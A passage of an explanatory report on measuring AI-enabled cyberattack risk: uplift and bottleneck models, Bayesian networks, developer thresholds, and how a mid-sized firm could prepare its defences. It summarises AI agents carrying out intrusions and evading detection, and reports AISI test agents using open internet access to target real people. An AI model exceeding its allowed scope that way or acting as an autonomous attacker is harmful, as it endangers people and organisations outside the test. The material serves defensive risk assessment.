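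Uplift is the change in H when attackers add AI to the means they already have. It can come from more attacks, a better chance of success, or access to larger and better-defended targets. AI can also enable people who lacked the skill to become attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from companies and extort them. The campaign hit 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000.

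The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who use AI with attackers who get no real benefit from it. Many developers instead compare a new model with the models people can already use. Jackson and colleagues think this can make a growing danger look normal. If each new model raised expected harm by 20% over the last, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would multiply the harm by about six (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

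Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total when the factors depend on one another. Suppose one skilled attacker makes 100 attempts a year and succeeds half the time, while nine beginners make ten attempts each and always fail. Together they succeed 50 times. The average attacker makes 19 attempts and has a 5% success rate, so multiplying the averages gives 10 × 19 × 0.05 = 9.5 successes. Modeling each kind of attacker separately reduces this error.

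The formula doesn't fit accidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, where nobody chose to attack. To estimate the harm from such accidents, analysts would have to count test runs instead of attackers.

### Credential theft and espionage in numbers

The numbers in this table are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the factors behave.

| Factor | Mass credential theft, without AI | With AI | Patient espionage, without AI | With AI |
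|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 500 | 5,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $4,000 | $50 million | $60 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $180 million | $200 million | $900 million |

The harm from credential theft grows 18-fold, mostly because each thief makes ten times as many attempts. The average loss falls a little because agents also attack small victims a person would have ignored. The harm from espionage grows 4.5-fold, mostly because the success rate triples. Cheaper hacking doesn't give more states a reason to spy, and a spy who must stay hidden can't make thousands of attempts.

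AI adds more harm through espionage ($700 million) than through credential theft ($170 million), although credential theft has the larger proportional uplift. A government and an online shop could therefore disagree about which threat AI has worsened most and both be right. They would also want different defences. Limiting the number of login attempts from one address would obstruct credential thieves but have little effect on a spy who makes five careful attempts a year.

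Errors in the factors multiply. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in the worst case, or about 9 if the errors are independent and partly cancel out. The loss from espionage is especially hard to estimate. Tarnbeck could put a price on a lost contract, but a government can't easily price a stolen defence plan. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars to keep their scenarios comparable, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

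### Finding the costliest stage

Google DeepMind's method needs fewer of these numbers because it looks at the resources an attacker needs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI greatly reducing the time, money or skill needed for a previously demanding stage of an attack. They call such a stage a bottleneck.

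The researchers chose seven common types of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of other incidents. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type and picked tests that resemble those stages. The final step is to calculate a "cost differential score", which is meant to measure how much a model lowers the cost of attacking.

To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the effort needed to repeat 13 well-known attacks from 2010 or later, including the sabotage program Stuxnet and the supply-chain compromise of SolarWinds. They assumed a moderately skilled Google security specialist working without AI. The researchers converted working days to dollars at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

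Weaponization, which means preparing the exploit or malware, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. With so few attacks, a single one can distort an average. For example, the last stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it.

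The percentages also limit how much AI can save at a single stage. If a stage takes a share s of the cost and AI removes a fraction r of that, the new cost is

C′ = C × (1 − s × r)

An AI that did 90% of the weaponization would cut the cost of an average attack by about 32%. Reconnaissance would then make up 28% of the remaining cost, so it would be the next stage to make cheaper. AI would have to help at nearly every stage to make whole attacks ten times cheaper. This is one reason to take agents that link the stages more seriously than tools that write exploits.

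Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, which solved 11 of 50 unpublished puzzles. It did best on tasks about avoiding detection (40%) and worst on exploiting flaws (about 6%). These scores are now out of date, but they drew attention to evasion and persistence, which most tests at the time neglected.

The method relies on expert guesses both for how many days each stage takes and for converting a puzzle score into a saving. A model that solves 40% of evasion puzzles doesn't necessarily save a spy 40% of the work. The published results for Gemini consist of success rates and a heat map of possible savings, without dollar figures. The list of typical attacks is also based on past attacks, so it leaves out any kind that used to be too expensive to try.

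### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues want estimates that include a measure of uncertainty and change when new evidence arrives. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node is something that can vary, such as the quality of a phishing message, and each arrow shows that one node affects another.

Suppose analysts want to know how likely a Tarnbeck employee is to open a malicious email, again with invented numbers. An attacker with AI writes a convincing message 70% of the time. Tarnbeck's filter lets through 40% of convincing messages and 10% of clumsy ones. Staff open 30% of the convincing messages they receive and 5% of the clumsy ones. The chance that any one email succeeds is

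0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 8.6%

If attackers without AI write a convincing message only 20% of the time, their chance of success is 2.8%, so AI makes each email about three times as likely to work. Analysts can also use the network to work back from an outcome to its likely cause. If an employee has opened a malicious email, there is a 98% chance that the email was convincing, so better spelling checks would be a poor response. To see which defence lowers the risk most, analysts can change one number at a time.

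The inputs are test scores, incident records and expert judgement. The output is a probability for each possible state of a final node, such as a 10% chance that the risk is "intolerable". Experts choose the nodes and arrows and supply probabilities where nobody has data.

Analysts can treat an expert's guess as a set of imaginary observations, which real data gradually outweighs. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 10%, and analysts treat this as 20 observations with two successes. If four of the next ten real attacks succeed, the estimate rises to 20% (6 / 30). If they had treated the guess as 200 observations, the estimate would rise only to about 11% (24 / 210). The weight is also a judgement, and because so few AI attacks have been recorded, it can determine the estimate.

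Jackson and colleagues built only a small illustrative network, for phishing, and acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. Murray and colleagues used networks for all nine of their scenarios. They linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that people reported for rewards. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts. They then drew many random values from the estimated ranges to get a spread of possible harm.

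The results showed uplift in seven of the nine scenarios with 2025 models, and significantly more uplift once AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The best models have since come much closer to that on Cybench, so the higher estimate may now be more relevant for that benchmark. But neither benchmark tests deception of people, so the estimates for attack stages that involve it are extrapolations. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the humans, which is a reason for caution about the eight scenarios that depend on them.

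The networks also treat each stage as either a success or a failure. An intruder who reads half of Tarnbeck's bids before getting caught counts as having failed, even though the breach would still harm Tarnbeck.

### Environment, threat and capability

Liu and colleagues described each risk under three headings in an earlier edition of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, published in July 2025. The environment is where the agent works and what resources it has, such as a network of more than 50 hijacked computers or a state's secret facility with its own store of zero-days. The threat source is the person or group misusing the agent. Capability covers the agent's security knowledge and general skills such as coding and planning.

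Researchers score only capability. They use the other two headings to choose realistic tests, but they don't estimate how many such attackers exist or how often they would strike. The method therefore doesn't calculate expected harm, but puts each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green means routine release with monitoring, yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or release.

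The researchers suggested placing a model in the yellow zone for cyberattacks if it solves more than 40% of Cybench or scores more than 50% on PACEbench. No model they tested in mid-2025 exceeded either threshold. The highest scores were 25% on Cybench, for DeepSeek-R1, and about 42% on PACEbench, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Months later, Irregular reported a Cybench score of 82%, about twice the yellow-zone threshold. The two groups ran the benchmark differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between their results.

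Experts use their judgement most directly when setting the lines between zones. Liu and colleagues based the yellow lines on their test results, not on any estimate of harm, so a model at 41% isn't known to be more dangerous in practice than one at 39%. They set no score for the red line because they thought existing benchmarks were too unrealistic, and left that decision to security professionals. The method is cheap and quick to repeat, which makes it suitable for an early warning, but a government can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

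### Developers' thresholds

AI developers have to decide before releasing a model whether it needs special treatment. Most use thresholds written in words. The wording below comes from the versions that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026. The last column gives evidence that would fit each threshold.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Fitting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws | Success on long ranges with realistic defences, or real flaws found and exploited |
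| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Exploits for many current products, or success on hardened networks without a planned route |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | A comparison of skilled attackers with and without the model |
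| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An estimate of attackers, attempts, success and loss |

OpenAI's levels mainly describe what a model can do, so testers can check them fairly directly. Google DeepMind's levels are the closest to the expected-harm formula. They better reflect what people care about but are much harder to check, because a tester can't observe how many criminals will use a model next year.

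Words such as "reasonably", "significantly" and "severe" leave a developer a lot of room to decide that its own model falls short of a risk threshold, and numbers would leave less. The trial version of OpenAI's framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Magic, a smaller developer, still had a numerical threshold in its policy, a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure.

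The consequences also differ. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, including safety training and misuse filters, aimed at the abilities it has found. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no named risk level for cyberattacks, and the company replaced it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

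In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. The August wording suggests that OpenAI decided as a precaution, counting a model as Critical once tests can no longer show that it isn't.

Published tests come closer to meeting the half of the definition about working from only a goal than the half about "many" critical systems. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a database flaw, but that flaw affects only one product, and the model solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. It later succeeded on Zero Energy with only a goal to work from. AISI published that result three months after OpenAI's decision, so it supports the decision but doesn't explain why OpenAI made it.

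After the decision, OpenAI first paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company released Astra in September despite the Critical classification but, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

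### New abilities or cheaper old ones

People who agree on the test results still disagree about what has changed. Some think AI can suddenly do much more on its own. Jackson and colleagues describe the development from the extortion campaign of early 2025 to GTG-1002's operation later that year as a critical turning point, because the agents worked at a speed and scale that no human team could match. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy, where they made their own tools, is stronger evidence for this view.

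The other view is that AI makes familiar techniques faster and cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues reached this conclusion in March 2025, but the model they tested solved only one of their 12 hardest puzzles, so their evidence is out of date. Newer evidence from real attacks also supports this view. Baccio saw no new techniques in GTG-1002's campaign, and the National Cyber Security Centre saw no new weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks since September 2026.

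The disagreement matters in practice because scale and new ability change different parts of the formula. Scale raises the number of attackers and attempts, which makes no difference to a target where the chance of success is zero. If AI only adds scale, a company that does basic security well can stay fairly safe while careless companies suffer more. But that company is in danger too if AI also raises the chance of success against well-defended targets.

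The two can overlap, because an attack made up entirely of old steps may succeed only because it was fast enough to finish before the staff arrived in the morning. Murray and colleagues also estimated that AI increases both the number and the quality of attacks, and that no single factor accounts for most of the uplift. They based this estimate on judgement about 2025 models, not on observed attacks.

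Jackson and colleagues call 2025 a turning point, but they criticise developers for setting thresholds that focus on new kinds of attack. They think developers could therefore overlook gradual improvements in common techniques that shift the balance towards attackers. The credential-theft example supports their view, because the harm grew 18-fold without any new technique.

The best way to test the two views is to measure what share of attacks by agents without expert help succeed against well-defended organisations whose staff respond to alarms. If AI mainly adds scale, attempts should rise, but the success rate should stay close to what similar attackers achieved with conventional tools. If AI has made a jump in ability, the success rate should rise sharply, and investigators should find routes into networks that skilled intruders hadn't used before.

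Defenders need to count attempts as well as break-ins to tell whether AI agents have brought a jump in ability or cheaper versions of old techniques. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so a single spectacular break-in would fit either view. The Cairn campaign provides both counts, but nobody has reported how well defended the 1,200 sites were. Zero Energy provides a success rate against a hardened network, but that network had no security staff. For now, the tests favour a jump in ability, and the recorded attacks favour cheaper versions of old techniques. Both could be accurate if most attackers are still using models much weaker than the ones AISI tests.

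## How defenders prepare before an incident

Tarnbeck can find out which attacks would get through its own network and whether anyone would stop them in time, even though it can't settle whether AI has made attackers much more capable or only made attacks cheaper. To find out, it can list what it owns and whom it trusts, choose the attacks that would do the most harm, test the ways in, measure how long it takes to respond, and fix what fails.

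### What Tarnbeck owns and whom it trusts

The list starts with everything that can be reached from the internet. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) summarises the measures in the FBI's ARTEX alert, which include listing old systems and connections to other companies' software. People forget these. For example, Tarnbeck's IT manager would remember the customer portal but might leave out the file-transfer server. Each entry also needs an owner who knows whether the company still uses the system and has the authority to switch it off.

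AI systems belong on the list too. AWS advises companies to treat model servers and the servers that offer tools to agents as core infrastructure, and to set up logins and network controls before connecting them to the internet, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). In 2026, half of AWS's new AI decoys attracted an attacker within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024, and the fastest did so in 87 seconds. If a Tarnbeck programmer connects an experimental assistant to the internet at 9 a.m. and plans to add a password after lunch, an attacker may well find it before the password is in place.

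Tarnbeck should record what each supplier can reach and how to cut off that access. The outside IT firm can reach every office computer. The backup service may have permission to read all the company's email because an administrator approved it years ago. Tarnbeck also supplies the waterworks, so the system that builds its monitoring program and the key that signs the updates go near the top of the list.

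### Choosing the attacks that matter

Tarnbeck might rank a tampered update first, although it is the least likely attack, because it could reach every waterworks that uses the program and put the company out of business. Theft of customer records could come second, since agents make it easy to try against anyone. Spying on bids might come third, and an outage of the ordering system last if Tarnbeck has working backups. Another company could reasonably choose a different order.

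Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December 2026 to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the advice also covers risks a company has already decided to accept. Suppose Tarnbeck decided in 2024 to accept the risk from its old file-transfer server, reasoning that the server held nothing valuable and that nobody would spend two days trying to get from it to the pump designs. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took a little under two days and cost $429, so that reasoning no longer holds.

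### Where early warnings come from

Tarnbeck also needs to know what attackers are doing now, and decoys are one source of that information. AWS runs a network of decoys called MadPot, which records nearly two billion interactions a day. According to Computertrends, AWS combines these records with other data on traffic in its network, uses AI models to look for new attack techniques, and automatically turns the models' findings into signatures for its detection services.

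From 3 October to 5 November 2026, MadPot recorded the ARTEX agents stealing AI keys. Cybernews reports that the records also revealed a campaign that used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. On 17 October, MadPot recorded an attempt to use the PHP2Shell flaws, four days before they became public. AWS doesn't claim in its summary that anyone recognised the attempt that day, so the record may not have served as a warning.

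Decoys work best against attackers who attack any system they can find. A spy who wants only Tarnbeck's bids may never touch one, though state hackers have been caught this way. Amazon has described how Sandworm, a Russian-linked group, attacked a decoy it mistook for a security appliance, which helped Amazon warn a customer the group was targeting. Some attackers now look for decoys. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines that drops any target that absorbs ten infection attempts without returning a result. Signatures of known malware also help less when an agent writes its own tools during an attack, as Trend Micro saw in two separate campaigns.

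Defenders can learn more about attackers' plans from servers the attackers leave open than from decoys. The security firm Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles, and TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that about 10% of them also ran another common attack tool. The FBI's alert puts the number of consoles at more than 1,600, and Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host ARTEX. These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because some consoles presumably belong to legitimate testers, one group can run several, and careful operators don't expose theirs.

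A console may also display wrong numbers. NadMesh's control panel showed 17,700 total infections but gave a figure of 95,700 for the past 24 hours. The XLab researchers who published the panel used their own sensors and detected about 139 addresses a day spreading the malware.

Incident responders see what an intruder did inside a real company. But they arrive after the damage, see only the victims who call them, and can't always reconstruct how the intrusion began. Arctic Wolf, for example, couldn't determine how the users of AntiFox had first broken into some web servers. Coding agents can leave responders better evidence than human intruders do, because they store logs of their instructions on the machine that runs them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of such logs. But the machine running the agent often belongs to the attacker, so a victim's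 investigators may never see the logs.

A model's developer can read the attacker's instructions during the attack and ban the account. Anthropic found GTG-1002 this way. But developers can also be slow. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that used commercial Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks. Developers cannot see what attackers do with downloaded models.

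Tarnbeck could learn from these sources that criminals have started attacking file-transfer servers like its own. It needs its own monitoring to detect an agent currently inside its network, because it is unlikely to learn of that from these sources.

### AISI's test of its own cloud

AISI's July 2026 paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows what a company can learn by using agents to test its own systems. Over two weeks, AISI's engineers and security staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in the cloud platform its researchers use. They tested a separate copy with the same defences and no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to gain more rights, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

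The teams tried three methods. The easiest to start was giving a coding agent the platform's source code and asking for a security review. This produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than their labels suggested, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate choices by the engineers, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the findings, so this method used the most staff time.

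In the second method, an agent worked on its own inside the test copy. In the third, a security researcher steered a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand. Both methods found the same previously unknown flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers understood the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

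A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, so Tarnbeck could pay for such a system, see no alarms and wrongly conclude that it had no intruder. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud account and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't report how long the more advanced system took to react or whether its alerts would have stopped the attack.

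The study is a case report, so it doesn't establish how often agents find such flaws. AISI doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, but it reports that every model found something worth fixing, which is encouraging for companies without access to the strongest models.

Tarnbeck could run a smaller version on a copy of its systems, starting the agent once from the portal's server, once from a salesperson's laptop and once with the IT firm's credentials. The copy must have no route to the internet or the live network. Later in July, AISI's own test agents used open internet access to target real people, even though AISI has more experience with such tests than Tarnbeck. An engineer would also have to check the findings, and their time will probably cost more than the tokens.

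### Timing the response

Finding the ways in doesn't tell Tarnbeck whether it could stop somebody who used one. To stop an intruder before they gain privileged access, the company needs

time to detect + time to decide + time to isolate < time to privileged access

The FBI's figure for the right-hand side is under three hours in some intrusions, so Tarnbeck can plan for 180 minutes. Suppose an agent enters the portal at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. With invented but plausible delays, the left-hand side looks like this:

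| Delay in minutes | Today | Alarms read at night | Isolation also approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm goes off | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Somebody reads it | 400 | 15 | 15 |
| Decision to isolate | 90 | 150 | 5 |
| Isolation | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 535 | 210 | 65 |

Today, nobody reads the 2:20 a.m. alarm until the office opens at 9, and Tarnbeck cuts off the portal at 10:55. The 400-minute wait is longer than the whole attack, so Tarnbeck has to shorten it first. If Tarnbeck only approved isolation in advance, it would still be four and a half hours late. Paying an outside firm to read alarms at night brings the total down to 210 minutes, which is still half an hour too slow because the person on duty has to wake a director for permission. Approving isolation in advance removes that delay, and it is the cheapest change because it takes only a meeting and a written rule. With both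 changes, Tarnbeck has almost two hours to spare.

An office staffed for 40 of the week's 168 hours is empty 76% of the time, so the night column applies to most of the hours when an attack could happen. The Legal 500 also suggests approving or automating containment in advance. It warns that outside responders may be busy during a wave of attacks, so a company should have a contract with one before it needs help.

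The three-hour figure is for planning and may be too high or too low. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* says it draws on Microsoft's data, and Cybernews notes that the FBI's alert summarises 11 earlier reports without describing new incidents. Agencies that repeat the figure aren't adding independent evidence for it. Data can also be lost after an attacker gains privileged access, or without it. A spy who has that access still needs time to find the designs, while a thief could copy the customer records with only a salesperson's password. Tarnbeck should therefore work out a separate deadline for each attack on its list.

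Some attacks move too fast for people to respond. In the cloud break-in that Sysdig investigated, the intruder took eight minutes to get from stolen credentials to running code that created administrator keys. Tarnbeck's alarm, at 20 minutes, would come 12 minutes too late. A planted credential that no employee ever uses could trigger an earlier alarm. The agent in AWS's decoy tested its stolen credentials in less than ten seconds, so a planted credential would have exposed it almost at once. At that speed, isolation would also have to be automatic.

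Automatic isolation can also cause harm. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in industrial and medical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack. If Tarnbeck's software cuts off the portal by mistake, customers can't order for an hour, but cutting off a factory controller during a pump test may break the pump. Tarnbeck could reasonably let the software isolate the portal automatically and have a person decide whether to isolate the controller.

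All these delays are guesses. To measure them, Tarnbeck could trigger a harmless test alarm one night without telling the people on duty, and record when each step happens.

### What the NCSC and the FBI advise

The NCSC published its advice on the same day as the Zero Energy results. Help Net Security notes that the advice largely matches what American agencies recommend, and Haigh accepted that none of it was new. The table combines the advice with the FBI's measures and shows which stage of an attack each measure interrupts.

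| Measure | Source | Stage it interrupts | At Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unneeded internet access and put the rest behind a company login or private network | NCSC, FBI | Reconnaissance, initial access | Customers keep the portal, but its administration page goes behind the private network |
| Patch exposed systems within hours | NCSC | Initial access | The 14-day patching cycle ends for anything that faces the internet |
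| Replace or disconnect systems nobody can patch or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder is inside | NCSC | Initial access, persistence | The file-transfer server goes |
| Use passkeys, or a second login check where passkeys aren't possible | NCSC | Initial access, lateral movement | A password reused elsewhere no longer opens the portal's server |
| Search code and build systems for exposed secrets | FBI | Initial access, supply-chain compromise | The publishing key comes out of the settings file |
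| Limit rights and protect administrator accounts | NCSC, FBI | Privilege escalation, lateral movement | The portal's account can't reach the file server |
| Watch cloud identities, approved apps and unusual use of portals | FBI | Persistence, exfiltration | An alarm sounds when the backup app adds a credential |
| Prepare isolation, keep tested backups and rehearse | NCSC | Disruption | The ordering system can run again from a clean copy |

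The FBI also wants victims to save login records and other evidence before they revoke an intruder's credentials, but without delaying urgent containment. These aims can conflict during an incident. Tarnbeck can avoid having to choose between them if it continuously copies its logs to a place the intruder can't reach.

The best real-world evidence that such measures work against attackers who use AI comes from the FortiGate campaign of January and February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that the attacker got into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries. The attacker used management pages open to the internet and weak passwords without multi-factor authentication, and did not exploit any FortiGate flaw. The first and fourth measures in the table would have closed that route.

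CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls* reports that the attacker moved on to easier targets when they met better defences. Carrier Management (2026) reports that, inside networks, the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated routes. Basic defences therefore help a company, but partly by diverting the attacker to other companies. Defenders can infer little from this about a spy who wants Tarnbeck in particular and won't move on.

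The main counterevidence is Zero Energy, in which the Astra models took control of a hardened network in every completed run. Gaps in the range's defences helped them, so the result doesn't show that hardening is useless, but it does suggest that hardening alone won't keep out the strongest models for long. Haigh thinks such attacks are detectable, but that detection helps only defenders who react in time. Mathur reports that AISI also lists the need to "avoid or outpace" a security team among the barriers a real attacker would still face.

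Researchers could measure how much a defence helps by running the same agent many times against the same network with that defence switched on and off, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The NCSC's November report, covered in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, claims that existing tools and standards work against AI-powered attacks. For now, that claim rests mostly on the fact that recorded attacks have used familiar weaknesses, which is a fair reason to start with the basics.

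### Early access to strong models

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their strongest models for security work. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from public release in spring 2026 after the model found thousands of flaws in widely used software, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. OpenAI runs the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that users of GPT-6.2 Astra need separate verification for its cyber functions.

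A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Two British government pilots with leading models have helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that some would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Defenders have limited time, as AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading models.

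One objection is that governments and large companies get the head start while a firm with 400 employees waits. Chichester speaks of "democratizing" penetration testing, but a small firm may not pass a developer's checks, or may have nobody to read the results if it does. There seems to be no public count of small organisations given access, so it's hard to say how unequal the arrangement is.

Supporters can answer that Tarnbeck benefits even without having access itself. If the maker of its portal software uses a restricted model to find 30 flaws, every customer gets the fixes. But attackers can learn from each fix where the flaw was. A customer that patches within hours ends up safer, while one that takes 14 days leaves 30 newly revealed flaws open during that time. Early access for its suppliers could therefore leave Tarnbeck worse off for a while unless it also learns to patch faster.

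The missing model may not be Tarnbeck's main problem. All the models in AISI's cloud study found something useful, but experienced engineers were scarce. Public help is available for some of the basics. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists the NCSC's free Early Warning service and Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for protection against common attacks. A newer NCSC scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation, offers realistic testing by approved firms, but it is for critical organisations. These may include the waterworks, but probably not the company that makes its pumps.

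The Legal 500 suggests that organisations without the staff for monitoring and response should buy these services from outside. Tarnbeck's IT firm could offer a similar service using restricted models, passing the developer's checks once and then testing all its clients' systems. Small companies would benefit at little cost to each. But the firm would also hold a detailed record of every client's weaknesses, and an attacker who stole it could skip most of the work of finding them.
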